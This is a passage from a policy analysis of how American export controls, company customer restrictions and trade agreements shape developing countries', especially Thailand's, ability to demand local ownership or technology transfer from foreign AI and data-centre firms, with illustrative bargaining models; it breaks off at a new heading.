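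The rule's stated purpose is security. The Bureau says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. But the exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage. A Thai or Japanese telecoms company that wants advanced chips for a site in Bangkok has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor there does not.

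A three-month wait for a licence would cost a Thai operator about $136 million if delay cost as much in Thailand as Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a $10 billion American site. The exclusion therefore works in Thailand a little like a majority-ownership rule favouring Americans.

### A Thai majority in an American data centre

Suppose an American cloud company is building a data centre through a wholly owned Thai subsidiary, and Thailand then requires local partners to hold 51 per cent. Thailand does not require this of the data centres it promotes, but a future government might. The table compares how the company would fare under Thailand's Foreign Business Act and the American exclusion.

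| Who owns the company that receives and uses the chips | Thai under the Act? | Free of the American licence? |
|---|---|---|
| American company, 100% | No | Yes, if the exporter reports |
| One Thai group with 51% of shares and votes, American company with 49% | Yes | Probably not |
| Many small Thai investors with 51%, American company with 49% | Yes | Unclear |
| Thai investors with 51% of the capital but few votes, American company with the rest | Yes | Possibly |
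| American company, renting space in a building that a Thai-majority company owns | No, but the landlord is | Probably yes |

In the second case, the Thai group can outvote the American company and would normally count as the parent. Because the group is headquartered in Bangkok, the exporter would have to apply for a licence. The Bureau might well grant it, since the group is Thai rather than Chinese. But by obeying Thai law, the American company would have lost its head start over Thai competitors, and the licence could come with conditions on security or customers.

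The case of many small investors is harder, because the Bureau's description of the exclusion refers to the location of the headquarters and gives no ownership percentage. If seventeen unconnected Thai investors held 3 per cent each, the American company would be by far the largest shareholder and could argue that it was still the ultimate parent. A careful exporter would ask the Bureau before shipping.

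The Bureau does use an ownership percentage in some of its other rules. One rule (Federal Register, 2025) extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign affiliate in which they own at least 50 per cent. A later notice (Federal Register, 2025) stayed that rule until 9 November 2026, so it applies again unless the government has extended the stay. A similar percentage in the November chip rule would make a Thai joint venture easier to assess, but any venture with a 51 per cent Thai stake would probably lose the exclusion.

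Preference shares might satisfy both governments, because Thailand counts capital, not votes. If the Bureau looks mainly at control, a legally Thai company whose American shareholder has most of the votes would still have an American parent. Its Thai partners would hold most of the capital but decide very little. If Thailand also counted votes, the American company would probably have to choose between Thai status and the exclusion.

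The two companies could also divide the site between them. The exclusion depends on where the "ultimate consignee or end user" is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). That is roughly the company that receives the chips or the one that uses them. If the American company does both, it should not matter that Thais own the land, the building and the cooling system. The Thai owners would collect rent but have no say over the computing.

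A change of ownership after the chips arrive could also require a licence, because the rule also covers transfers within a country. If the American subsidiary sold its chips to a new Thai-majority company, it would probably need one. It is less clear whether a licence would be needed if Thai partners bought shares in the subsidiary itself, since the chips would stay with the same company. But AI chips become outdated within several years, so the licence question would come up again with the next shipment.

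A duty to train Thai technicians, or to reserve a tenth of the computing for Thai universities, does not change the ultimate parent. Thailand can therefore ask for skills or capacity without causing an American investor to lose its exclusion, which is a good reason to prefer these conditions to a demand for shares.

### Checks on a data centre's customers

The rule on Chinese customers applies even to American-owned data centres. It takes effect when a site, or several linked sites, supplies such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That is enough to run a large model for many users but far too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

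Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for people. ByteDance could therefore still rent chips in Thailand to recommend TikTok videos, but it might need a licence to train a large language model on those chips. The details may change, since the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

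Data centres and chip exporters must also check their customers for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. That will be difficult in Thailand, where a nominee can hide a Chinese owner from both Thai officials and American exporters. But exporters now have a strong reason to ask who paid for a Thai company's shares, because each violation of American export law can bring prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million, far more than the Thai fine for using nominees.

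The Bureau also warns host governments that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, tighten its access to chips or downgrade its status under American export rules. Thailand therefore has another reason to enforce its nominee law, at least in data centres.

### American ownership as a condition of support

The American AI Exports Program uses a 51 per cent test of its own. The government invites groups of companies to put together complete AI packages for foreign buyers, including chips, data systems, models, security and applications. It promotes the packages it selects, or "designates". Their sellers may get help from American diplomats, faster export licensing and referrals for public finance, though the government guarantees none of these.

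Ownership conditions matter most for models. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires Americans to own and control at least 51 per cent of any company that owns a model's intellectual property. It also bars companies and citizens of a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, from owning or controlling such a company.

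This test applies to the owner of the model, so Thailand could still require a 51 per cent Thai share in a local sales company. The owner can remain in California while a Thai company, which the programme calls a local implementation partner, installs the package and trains its users. A Thai majority is therefore easier to reconcile with this programme than with the chip rule, but only because the Thai owners would have no share in the model.

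For hardware, the government presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This threshold can be hard to meet even with American brands, since Nvidia designs its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan. The government can still select a package that falls short, and meeting the threshold does not guarantee selection.

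The call for proposals makes two exceptions that could help foreign developers:

- **Open-weight models.** The model's owner does not have to be American if a qualifying American-owned company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. Models from Chinese developers remain excluded.
- **National champions.** A foreign company can supply the models, or the largest part of the hardware, in a package for its own country, if American officials decide that this serves the national interest of the United States.

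Singapore's open-weight SEA-LION model illustrates how these conditions would work. Its developer could be the national champion in a package for Singapore but not for Thailand, though an American company could still include SEA-LION in a Thai package under the open-weight exception. The call does not specify what would happen if a later version were built on a Chinese model. A strict reading of the ban could create difficulties for developers in the region, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

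Applicants may describe plans to train workers or use local partners, but they do not have to. A host could still bargain for training, because the American government says a proposal is generally stronger when US support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. A buyer with a serious Chinese offer therefore has more bargaining power than one that has already ruled out Chinese suppliers.

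The first round closed on 30 June 2026. The government planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so the last decisions were due around 19 September. A few days later, the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page still named no designated package. It also listed a second route, for groups that form to win a particular foreign deal, as "coming soon". Officials may have selected packages without announcing them there, but no host country had a public example to use in its own negotiations.

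### The June 2026 order and the control on weights

Customers can check in advance whether they pass an ownership test. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled them worldwide, so every customer lost access, regardless of who owned the customer. The government later withdrew its directive, and the models returned on 1 July.

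The legal basis is disputed. According to Wiley, the Commerce Department had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it from abroad, provided the program stays on an American server and the users can't download any code. Anthropic's ordinary customers use its models this way, so on that view there was no export for the department to control.

Advisory opinions are not statutes, and officials can change their interpretation, which favours the government. The department can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it did with some of Nvidia's chips for China in 2022. But such a letter must still concern something that export law covers. The directive's quick withdrawal made it less likely that a court would decide whether export law covers remote use of a model.

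A White House order of the same month had called for voluntary testing of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. If so, the access of a host country's hospitals to the best American models would depend on decisions with few published criteria. Owning 51 per cent of the local sales company would not have kept the service running in June.

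The US government did once publish specific criteria for model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added certain advanced closed models to the list of controlled technologies. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Open-weight models were exempt.

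The government never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule formally deleted it. A developer would therefore no longer need a licence to give Thailand a copy of its weights merely because they were on the list. Other restrictions remain, such as those on dealings with blacklisted organisations, and the June order showed that officials may intervene without a listed control. For now, the main obstacle is usually the developer, which has commercial and security reasons to keep its weights private.

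### Companies' limits on their customers

AI developers can refuse customers without waiting for their government to act. Most of their restrictions depend on the customer's location. OpenAI, for example, began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. A Chinese company could avoid such a block by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and signing up from there.

Anthropic responded to this problem in September 2025 with an ownership test. It said it would no longer serve organisations controlled by companies from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation that such companies own more than 50 per cent of, directly or indirectly. Anthropic said Chinese law could force companies to share data with the state, and that subsidiaries could distil its models to help build competing ones.

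A host country's majority-ownership rule could help a local company pass Anthropic's ownership test. If a Thai bank and a Chinese technology group set up a joint venture, and Thai law limits the Chinese group to 49 per cent, the venture falls below Anthropic's threshold. It could still fail if the Chinese partner controlled it through extra votes or a management contract. An equal partnership would be foreign under Thai law but would not exceed Anthropic's threshold of "more than 50 per cent" unless the Chinese partner held one more share.

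A company may struggle to enforce such an ownership test. An exporter may spend weeks checking who will receive a $100 million shipment, but a developer has huge numbers of small customers who sign up online. A Chinese group could buy through a nominee or a reseller. Unlike the exporter, though, the developer can cut off a customer as soon as it discovers the real owner.

### Money and investment in return for chips

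A supplier country can also ask for payment. Pillsbury (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the American government received 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review of licence applications. Applicants must also identify certain remote users and their ultimate parents. Under this arrangement, China gets chips less advanced than Nvidia's best, and the United States receives revenue but gains no technical knowledge.

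Under a deal announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home with American technology. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary version would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised a first shipment to G42, equivalent to at most 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and attached security and reporting conditions.

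Matching investment reverses the usual performance requirement by making the customer invest in the supplier's country. It roughly doubles the capital a customer needs, so a $10 billion site in Abu Dhabi would require about another $10 billion in the United States. The American site can earn a profit, so the customer's cost is only what it gives up by investing there instead of in its preferred project. A state with a large investment fund can afford this, but a poorer one would probably have to borrow.

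Such an investment could also help the customer learn. If the Emirates owned part of an American data centre, they could ask to place their engineers there. The announced terms do not include this, and the American government, which screens foreign investments for security risks, may insist on a passive stake. In that case the investor would receive dividends but little know-how.

### Joint ventures on the supplier's terms

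A supplier that can ask for money and matching investment could presumably also ask for a joint venture or training for its own people. The United States has little reason to want training in AI models, because its companies already lead. American engineers might learn about local languages or building in a hot climate, but a developer can hire people with those skills without involving its government.

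A demand for technology transfer makes more sense where the supplier leads in one part of the industry and lags in another. South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, but South Korea has no AI developer that matches the leading American ones. Its government could in principle tell an American company that it would get memory sooner if it trained fifty Korean researchers on its largest models. The plan would be risky, because Micron, an American memory maker, would gladly take the orders, and the United States could retaliate. The researchers would also probably not see the methods their host most wanted to protect.

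The United States lacks experience in making the most advanced chips and has sought to gain it by hosting a foreign manufacturer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, agreed to build factories in Arizona with American subsidies. Before the first factory opened, TSMC sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training. The engineers gained practical experience without a joint venture, as TSMC wholly owns the Arizona business.

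A supplier that wants control has a stronger reason to ask for a joint venture. It could insist on a majority stake in any foreign data centre that receives its best chips, or require that its own nationals run the machines. Security officials could supervise such a site more easily. But local engineers would lose the jobs in which they could learn most about AI systems. The arrangement could also break Thailand's rule that Thais must fill half of the management and specialist posts in a promoted data centre.

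The two sides could divide the jobs, with Thai engineers running the power, cooling and networks and managing the site, and American staff handling the chips and any private weights. That might meet both governments' formal requirements. But a Thai engineer could then spend years at the data centre without working on a model, unless the contract also created a separate Thai team with its own chips and an open-weight model to train.

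## When a foreign AI company would accept the terms

A foreign company accepts a host country's terms if it expects to earn more by entering than by staying out. Foreign carmakers accepted China's joint-venture requirement partly because high tariffs left them few other ways to reach Chinese buyers. An AI company can often sell access to its model over the internet, so it has a much stronger reason to refuse.

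### The company's choice in numbers

The company enters if:

s × P − q × L > A

Here P is the profit the company would make in the country, s is the share of that profit it may keep, q is the chance that sharing its technology creates a competitor, and L is what that competitor would cost it in other markets. A is the profit the company can make without entering the country.

Suppose, using invented figures, that local profit is 100, the company may keep 49 per cent of it, and entry carries a 10 per cent risk of losing 300 elsewhere. Entry is then worth 0.49 × 100 − 0.10 × 300, or 19, and the company would gain by accepting the terms if its best alternative is worth less than that.

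| Company and terms | Entering | Staying out | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Carmaker that tariffs shut out, 49% share, technology transfer | 19 | 0 | Enters |
| AI company that can sell from abroad, same terms | 19 | 60 | Refuses |
| Same AI company, host blocks all remote sales | 19 | 0 | Enters |
| Same AI company, a third of remote sales get past the block | 19 | 20 | Refuses |
| AI company that can sell from abroad, full ownership, technology transfer | 70 | 60 | Enters |

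The AI company would accept technology transfer only if it could keep more than 90 per cent of the local profit. If the host asked only for shares, the company would still refuse, because it would keep 49 per cent of the profit and needs 60. A host that wants skills can therefore make a refusal more likely by also demanding shares.

In these sums, the local partners pay nothing for their 51 per cent. If they paid a fair price of 51, entry would be worth 70 to the AI company, and it would accept. Investors paid $775 million for 51 per cent of Arm China, for example. But investors who pay a fair price can expect only the return they would get on other shares, plus some voting rights. An ownership rule brings a country extra income only if the company has to sell for less than the fair price, which is also why the company would refuse.

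A company that rejects a country's terms for a data centre would usually build it in another country. The law firm Fangda Partners judges that Thailand's terms would not give big investors an adequate return without the Board of Investment's privileges.

SpaceX, which sells Starlink satellite internet, has refused local-ownership terms even where it seems to gain nothing by staying out of the market. In November 2025 Thailand's digital minister asked whether the company could offer part of its service, or just sell equipment, without owning all of its Thai subsidiary. The Nation's *DES rejects Starlink's full ownership over Thai law* (2025) reports that the company's representative said no. Namibia rejected Starlink's licence applications in March 2026, partly because the company was wholly foreign-owned and had no exemption from a 51 per cent local-ownership rule (Nyaungwa, 2026). ITWeb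 Africa's *Namibia rejects Starlink license appeal* reports that the regulator has since dismissed Starlink's appeal.

Fear of setting a precedent could explain these refusals. Suppose SpaceX gained 49 by accepting a minority share in Thailand, and a country where it already earned 100 then demanded the same terms. It would lose 51 there, more than it gained in Thailand. A leading AI company also sells in many countries, so it has the same reason to refuse the first such demand.

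SpaceX may also have hoped that the American government would get it better terms. It told the minister that a White House announcement required full foreign ownership, but Thai officials could not find such an announcement.

### What blocking remote access would cost

A government could make entry more attractive by blocking the AI company's remote service. Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. The ban was over personal data rather than ownership, but it let researchers measure what happens when users suddenly lose access to a model.

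*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for writing software together. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the block, then recovered. The use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose sharply, so a host's block is unlikely to end remote sales. But companies and public bodies, which pay the most, would probably comply more often than individuals.

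Later studies disagree about how much harm the ban did. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised 2024) compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. It found no significant overall effect, though less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered four months and 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. It found that losing access cut productivity by 6.4 per cent and slowed the learning of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent, and that novices had gained the most productivity from ChatGPT.

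The longer study is the better guide to a lasting block, because four days of data show little more than the first disruption. But the longer study measures productivity by activity on GitHub, which is not the same as the value of the software, and programmers could still use other AI tools during the ban. A government that blocked every foreign model would do more harm than Italy did, particularly now that models do much more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT did in early 2023.

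The fall in learning should worry a host that wants technology transfer, since a block meant to win training for a few hundred engineers could slow down everyone who already learns with the model. Local users could also lose more than the shares are worth. Suppose they gain 200 a year from the service beyond what they pay for it. In a three-month block they would lose 50, about what a 51 per cent stake would earn its local owners in a year. The company can make the same calculation, and it may wait for angry users to change the government's mind.

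### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 how a host government gains power over a foreign investor once the investor has spent its money. Before a mining company digs, it can choose among countries, and governments offer low taxes to attract it. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, so the government can ask for more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date.

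Suppose a data centre costs 500 to build and earns 100 a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company would build it only if taxes and other duties took no more than 50 a year. Once the data centre is running, the company earns more by operating it than by closing it as long as the state takes less than 100 a year.

*AI’s Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, applies Vernon's idea to data centres and chip factories. A government can raise a tax rate it had agreed to, renegotiate the supply of land or power, or in extreme cases seize the site. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* points out that a software business can move its work, while a campus that depends on a particular grid connection can't move. Quinn Emanuel is a law firm that has an interest in stressing this risk, because it offers to protect investors from it through investment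 treaties, but it is right that data centres are harder to move than software.

Thailand may soon test this theory. In March 2026 its telecoms regulator said it was considering a stricter class of licence for data centres, which could limit foreign ownership (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Thailand Considers Restricting Foreign Ownership of Data Centers*, 2026). Most projects were still at the land-purchase or construction stage, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, so many investors had spent some money but could still cancel their chip orders. In September a new national committee endorsed a draft data-centre policy and told four subcommittees to write the detailed standards (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Thailand Advances National Policy Framework For Data Centers*, 2026).

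A host government also loses its power over a data centre sooner than its power over a mine, because AI chips become outdated within several years and a company whose taxes have just doubled can decline to buy the next generation. *AI's Political Impact* warns that companies which fear sudden rule changes may commit for shorter periods and transfer fewer skills. A government that treats one data centre harshly may therefore get less skills training from the next.

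A developer that serves its model from abroad has almost nothing at stake in the country. Its bargaining position may even improve, because a hospital that has built its procedures around one model finds it hard to switch. If the host persuades a developer to hand over its weights, the developer loses most of its leverage at once, because it can then withhold only updates and support. It would therefore want most of its payment in advance.

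Who pays for the data centre also matters. If the host's investment fund finances it, the host has spent money it cannot get back, so the developer can ask for better terms when the contract comes up for renewal.

### What developing countries can offer or withhold

**Market size.** A larger market raises both sides of the inequality, because remote sales grow along with local profit. If every market figure in the example were five times as large, the AI company would still refuse a 49 per cent share, because entry would be worth 215 and staying out 300. Entry with full ownership and technology transfer would be worth 470, and its advantage over staying out would rise from 10 to 170. A large market therefore improves a country's chances of getting skills more than its chances of getting shares.

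India has such a market, and it also bargains as a buyer. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes a public pool of about 18,000 AI chips that private companies own and run. The government pays part of the cost and decides who may use the chips and at what price. Some start-ups that benefit give the state a 2 to 4 per cent stake. Sharma and Munga doubt that smaller countries could copy this alone, because they lack India's budget, engineers and bargaining power.

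The United States, China and Europe received almost 85 per cent of the investment in very large data centres in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Powering data centers in emerging markets* (2026). Other countries have to offer something scarce. Some could offer "stranded" electricity, which producers can't sell because it is too far from customers or comes when demand is low. Malaysia offers land next to crowded Singapore, and Costa Rica generates 98 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources (GZERO Media, *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*). But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that companies value speed more than cheap power. A ministry that can shorten the wait for permits may therefore have more to offer than one with cheap hydropower.

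*AI's Political Impact* is sceptical that minerals or data would give a country much influence. Ore gives a country little influence if another country has to process it. Data in many developing countries is scattered across government offices and hundreds of language communities, many of them too small to justify a special model.

A government can reserve its own contracts for companies that accept its terms, without cutting off anyone's access to AI. If a contract adds 20 to a developer's profit and the required training costs 5, the developer gains 15 and can keep selling to everyone else from abroad. The government needs to buy enough to make the terms worth accepting. If every good supplier refuses, public services will have to use a worse model.

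Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business tasks at a fraction of the price of American ones, according to ORF Middle East. They are a few months behind the best closed models, but a host country that can fall back on them risks less by refusing an American offer. China's Digital Silk Road programme also aims to build data centres and AI laboratories in developing countries.

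This competition helps the host more in getting low prices than in getting shares. Suppose cheap Chinese models halve the American company's profits, to 50 if it enters and 30 if it sells from abroad. Entry on the original terms would then be worth 24.5 − 30, or −5.5, and the company would stay out even if the host blocked its remote service. Mixing Chinese and American parts can also cause technical problems and expose a country to conflicting rules from the two governments.

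A host country's trade with the company's home country can also weaken its bargaining position. A telecoms source told The Nation that opening the market to Starlink had been a key condition for cutting the American tariff on Thai goods from 36 to 19 per cent. According to the Thai news site RYT9, a Thai trade official said in August 2026 that satellite internet was the one business in which Thailand did not want American investment, and that the issue would come up in the next trade talks. A country that exports a lot to the United States may face higher tariffs on unrelated goods if it keeps a strict ownership rule.

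### Bargaining together

Countries that compete for the same data centre tend to undercut each other until they give up what they could have charged. Suppose two neighbours could each collect 40 a year in tax without driving the company out of the region. If both insist on 40, each has an even chance of winning the site and can expect 20 a year on average. A country that cuts its demand to 35 would win the site and collect 35, unless its neighbour then cut to 30. *AI's Political Impact* warns of such a race and mentions Uzbekistan's tax exemptions and discounted electricity, and India's long tax holiday.

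Starlink's progress in South-East Asia shows how one country's decision puts pressure on the next. Vietnam's talks with SpaceX stopped in late 2023 because lawmakers would not relax the limits on foreign ownership, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ownership limits halt SpaceX-Vietnam Starlink talks* (2024). Vietnam later waived the limit for a trial scheme, and Starlink began commercial service there on 13 August 2026. A week later, the Thai minister denied that he was blocking progress and said Starlink was welcome if it shared ownership with Thais as the law requires, according to Post Today's *Starlink ทำธุรกิจในไทยได้ หากถูกกฎหมาย ไม่หวั่นดราม่าเทียบกับ NT* (2026).

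Countries should find it easier to bargain jointly over access to models than over data centres. Each data centre can go to only one country, but a developer can serve ten countries as easily as one, so one member of the group can gain access without another losing it.

Small countries could also get a developer to accept technology transfer by sharing one laboratory. Suppose a developer could earn 20 in a country by entering with full ownership, or 12 by serving it from abroad. If a local laboratory brings the same expected loss of 30 as before, entry is worth −10 and the developer refuses. If ten such countries share one laboratory, entry is worth 170 (200 less 30), compared with 120 from abroad, and the developer accepts. This assumes that a shared laboratory is no more likely to create a competitor than a national one. The ten governments would also have to agree on where to put it.

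Two existing projects show what governments can share. South Africa's public supercomputing centre serves researchers across southern Africa. In Latin America, more than thirty institutions have contributed to a shared collection of over 8 terabytes of text for a regional language model. Each institution usually keeps control of its own data. A foreign developer might be more interested in one collection of that size than in thirty small ones.

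Developing countries are unlikely to form a single bloc. Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that these countries differ too much in their abilities, dependencies and preferred rules, and expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable compute or data in local languages. The countries with the most to contribute may also have the least reason to join. India, for example, can get good terms by itself and might have to share them with weaker partners if it joined.

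Richer countries without a leading developer face a similar problem. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that countries outside the United States and China together have substantial computing power and most of the world's top researchers. A jointly built model would give them an alternative when negotiating with American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends the more modest goal of keeping enough capacity and choice to bargain, without trying to match the two leaders in everything. This looks more achievable, because a group of buyers can start with one joint contract, while a frontier model needs years of steady funding from governments that may change.

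### Negotiated deals or general mandates

A mandate sets the same terms for every company, even though one company may readily accept a condition that another would reject. In a negotiation, the government and the company can look for terms that are valuable to the country and easy for the company to meet. For example, a developer that would never give up 51 per cent of its local business might be willing to lend twenty engineers to the health ministry in return for a quick grid connection.

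Leicht argues that developers have good reasons to offer such deals, because a government can be a lasting customer when competition threatens to turn AI models into a cheap commodity. He advises governments to work out their needs before negotiating, because developers don't have the staff to do it for every country. A country that first wants one large cluster for training models might later need many small sites that respond quickly to machines in its factories. A contract can allow for such changes more easily than a statute.

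Critics reply that voluntary deals leave a country dependent on a supplier that can later change its mind. Chatham House warns that countries that align with one AI superpower have few options if its priorities shift, and may have to adopt its standards and values. Leicht shares much of this worry. In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he says he expects a bleak outcome by default for most countries that don't build frontier models.

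But a majority-ownership rule does little to reduce this dependence, because a company with 51 per cent local shareholders still needs the foreign model. Building a national alternative would reduce it more, but few developing countries can afford one. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns against trying to build one, and equally against assuming that good AI will always be available somewhere. Cai and Guan suggest contract terms that prevent lock-in. A ministry could, for example, insist on getting its data back in a form that other models can use, and test a replacement every year. Such terms would protect the ministry better than a seat on the local company's board.

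Private negotiation also gives officials more chances to favour their friends. In Indonesia, investigators found that officials had rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in return for kickbacks, costing the state 140.8 billion rupiah (about $8 million). A general rule is easier for the public to check. It can also help a weak negotiator, who can truthfully say that the law forbids further concessions.

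South Africa has been trying to offer foreign companies an alternative to its ownership rule. Its telecoms law requires at least 30 per cent ownership by historically disadvantaged groups. In December 2025 the communications minister told the regulator to consider letting foreign companies invest in local skills, small businesses or infrastructure instead (EWN, *Minister's directive could clear path for Starlink and other foreign tech firms*, 2025). If local profit were 100 and the investment cost 10 a year, a company would keep 90, compared with 70 if it gave up 30 per cent ownership. The country might gain more skills, but the people the ownership rule was meant to compensate would not get their shares. In May 2026 the regulator answered that the ownership rule stands unless the law changes (Parliament of South Africa, 2026).

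## What trade and investment agreements allow

Trade and investment agreements can prohibit a host country from imposing a condition even if a foreign company is willing to accept it. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let Thailand require majority Thai ownership of computer services companies, and they rarely restrict technology-transfer mandates. Several newer treaties ban such mandates but generally let governments offer tax breaks in return for training or research.

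### Ownership limits in services

Selling access to an AI model is a service, so the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. Article XVI lists six kinds of restriction on market access. Four limit quantities, such as the number of companies or the value of their sales. The other two are requirements for a particular legal form or a joint venture, and caps on foreign shareholding. Training slides from PACER Plus, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, give a 49 per cent limit on foreign shares as an example.

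These restrictions are illegal only in services that a country has agreed to open. According to a WTO working paper, each member chooses its own commitments and records them in a list called a schedule. A country can also make a restriction lawful by writing it into its schedule.

Thailand wrote its majority-ownership rule into its schedule of trade commitments. The schedule opens data processing, databases, some software services and advice on installing hardware only to local companies with at most 49 per cent foreign capital. The cap is 40 per cent for data processing over the public telecoms network.

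Thailand's GATS schedule uses a 1991 classification of services, so it doesn't mention cloud computing or AI. A model that customers reach over the internet seems closest to online data processing. If so, Thailand could require a local company that sells access to the model to be 60 per cent Thai-owned and still meet its GATS commitments. Thailand's current law is less restrictive than that, and the Treaty of Amity would protect American companies from most new limits.

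Thailand has less freedom to block a foreign model in order to force its developer into a joint venture. For online data processing supplied from abroad, its WTO services schedule mainly requires companies to use an authorised telecoms network. In a 2005 dispute over internet gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a complete ban on remote supply amounts to a quota of zero, which Article XVI of the services agreement forbids in sectors a country has committed to open. Thailand could try to justify a block on privacy or security grounds, but that would be hard if its ministers had already said they wanted shares.

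Technology transfer is not among the six restrictions. A technology-transfer requirement that applied only to foreign companies could break the separate rule of national treatment, which requires a country to treat foreign companies no worse than local ones. But that rule also depends on a country's commitments, and Thailand's schedule generally withholds national treatment from foreign companies' local businesses unless an entry grants it. GATS also gives developing countries some flexibility to attach conditions to market access aimed at strengthening their own service industries. It lists access to technology "on a commercial basis" as one means of doing so, which suggests paid licences rather than forced handovers.

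### Goods, and the cases against China

The WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures covers only trade in goods. It mainly targets local-content rules, which require investors to buy local products. Thailand ended its local-parts rules for carmakers in 2000, when the agreement's grace period for developing countries ran out. During the negotiations, the United States also wanted to restrict technology-transfer and local-ownership requirements, but developing countries resisted and the final text left both out.

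The agreement does not normally cover a requirement to teach local engineers how to build a gearbox, because such a requirement does not discriminate against imported gearboxes. A requirement to teach them how to train an AI model is even further outside its scope.

However, data-centre equipment counts as goods, and the agreement also covers local purchases that a company must make to get a benefit. Thailand has a defence, because its tax break for data centres lets a company hire specialist Thai firms instead of using Thai-made equipment. A complaining country could reply that the tax break still rewards buying Thai products.

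Brazil lost a case of this kind in 2018, when the WTO's appeal judges upheld much of a ruling against tax advantages for goods made in Brazil, including electronics. Brazil then replaced its electronics scheme with tax credits based on companies' research spending. Its new data-centre scheme also includes a research requirement, which is easier to defend than a requirement to buy Brazilian servers.

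Neither of the two WTO cases against China's technology-transfer rules led to a ruling. In March 2018 the United States complained that Chinese law gave foreign patent holders weaker rights than Chinese ones when they licensed technology. The European Union filed its own complaint in June and widened it in December to cover pressure on joint ventures, including those making electric cars. After China deleted the disputed licensing clauses in March 2019, the United States suspended its case, and the panel's authority lapsed in 2021. The European Union never took its case to a panel.

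The complaints therefore set no precedent on whether WTO law forbids technology-transfer mandates. Even rulings on them would have been an uncertain guide for other countries, because the American case concerned patents and the European one relied partly on special commitments that China made when it joined the WTO. Thailand, a founding member, never made those commitments.

### Treaties that ban transfer requirements

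The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has been in force since December 2018. Its members include Japan, Malaysia, Vietnam and Britain, but not Thailand or the United States. Article 9.10 bars member governments from requiring investors to transfer "a particular technology, a production process or other proprietary knowledge" to someone in their territory. The ban also covers investors from non-member countries, so Vietnam may not impose this requirement on an American company. The American government cannot bring a case under the agreement, however, because it has not joined.

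The same article allows a government to require an investor to train local workers, as long as the training doesn't involve transferring a particular technology. This makes the most valuable tacit know-how the hardest to demand legally. A government could normally require a course on data-centre cooling, but requiring a developer to teach local engineers its unpublished methods for training its latest model would probably break the rule.

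Under Article 14.17, a member may not demand source code, or access to it, as a condition for selling or using software from another member. The ban applies only to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

Thailand and China both belong to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which took effect in January 2022. Its investment chapter prohibits technology-transfer requirements, but exempts Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar from this rule. By joining, China gave up a policy it had used for decades, at least towards its RCEP partners.

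The investment chapter of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) bans governments from requiring investors to transfer technology. Services are largely covered in another chapter, so the ban may protect a foreign chip factory better than a foreign cloud company. Thailand's schedule of services commitments, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the general 49 per cent cap on foreign shares unless an entry allows more. RCEP members agreed only to hold discussions on source code.

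### American agreements since 2025

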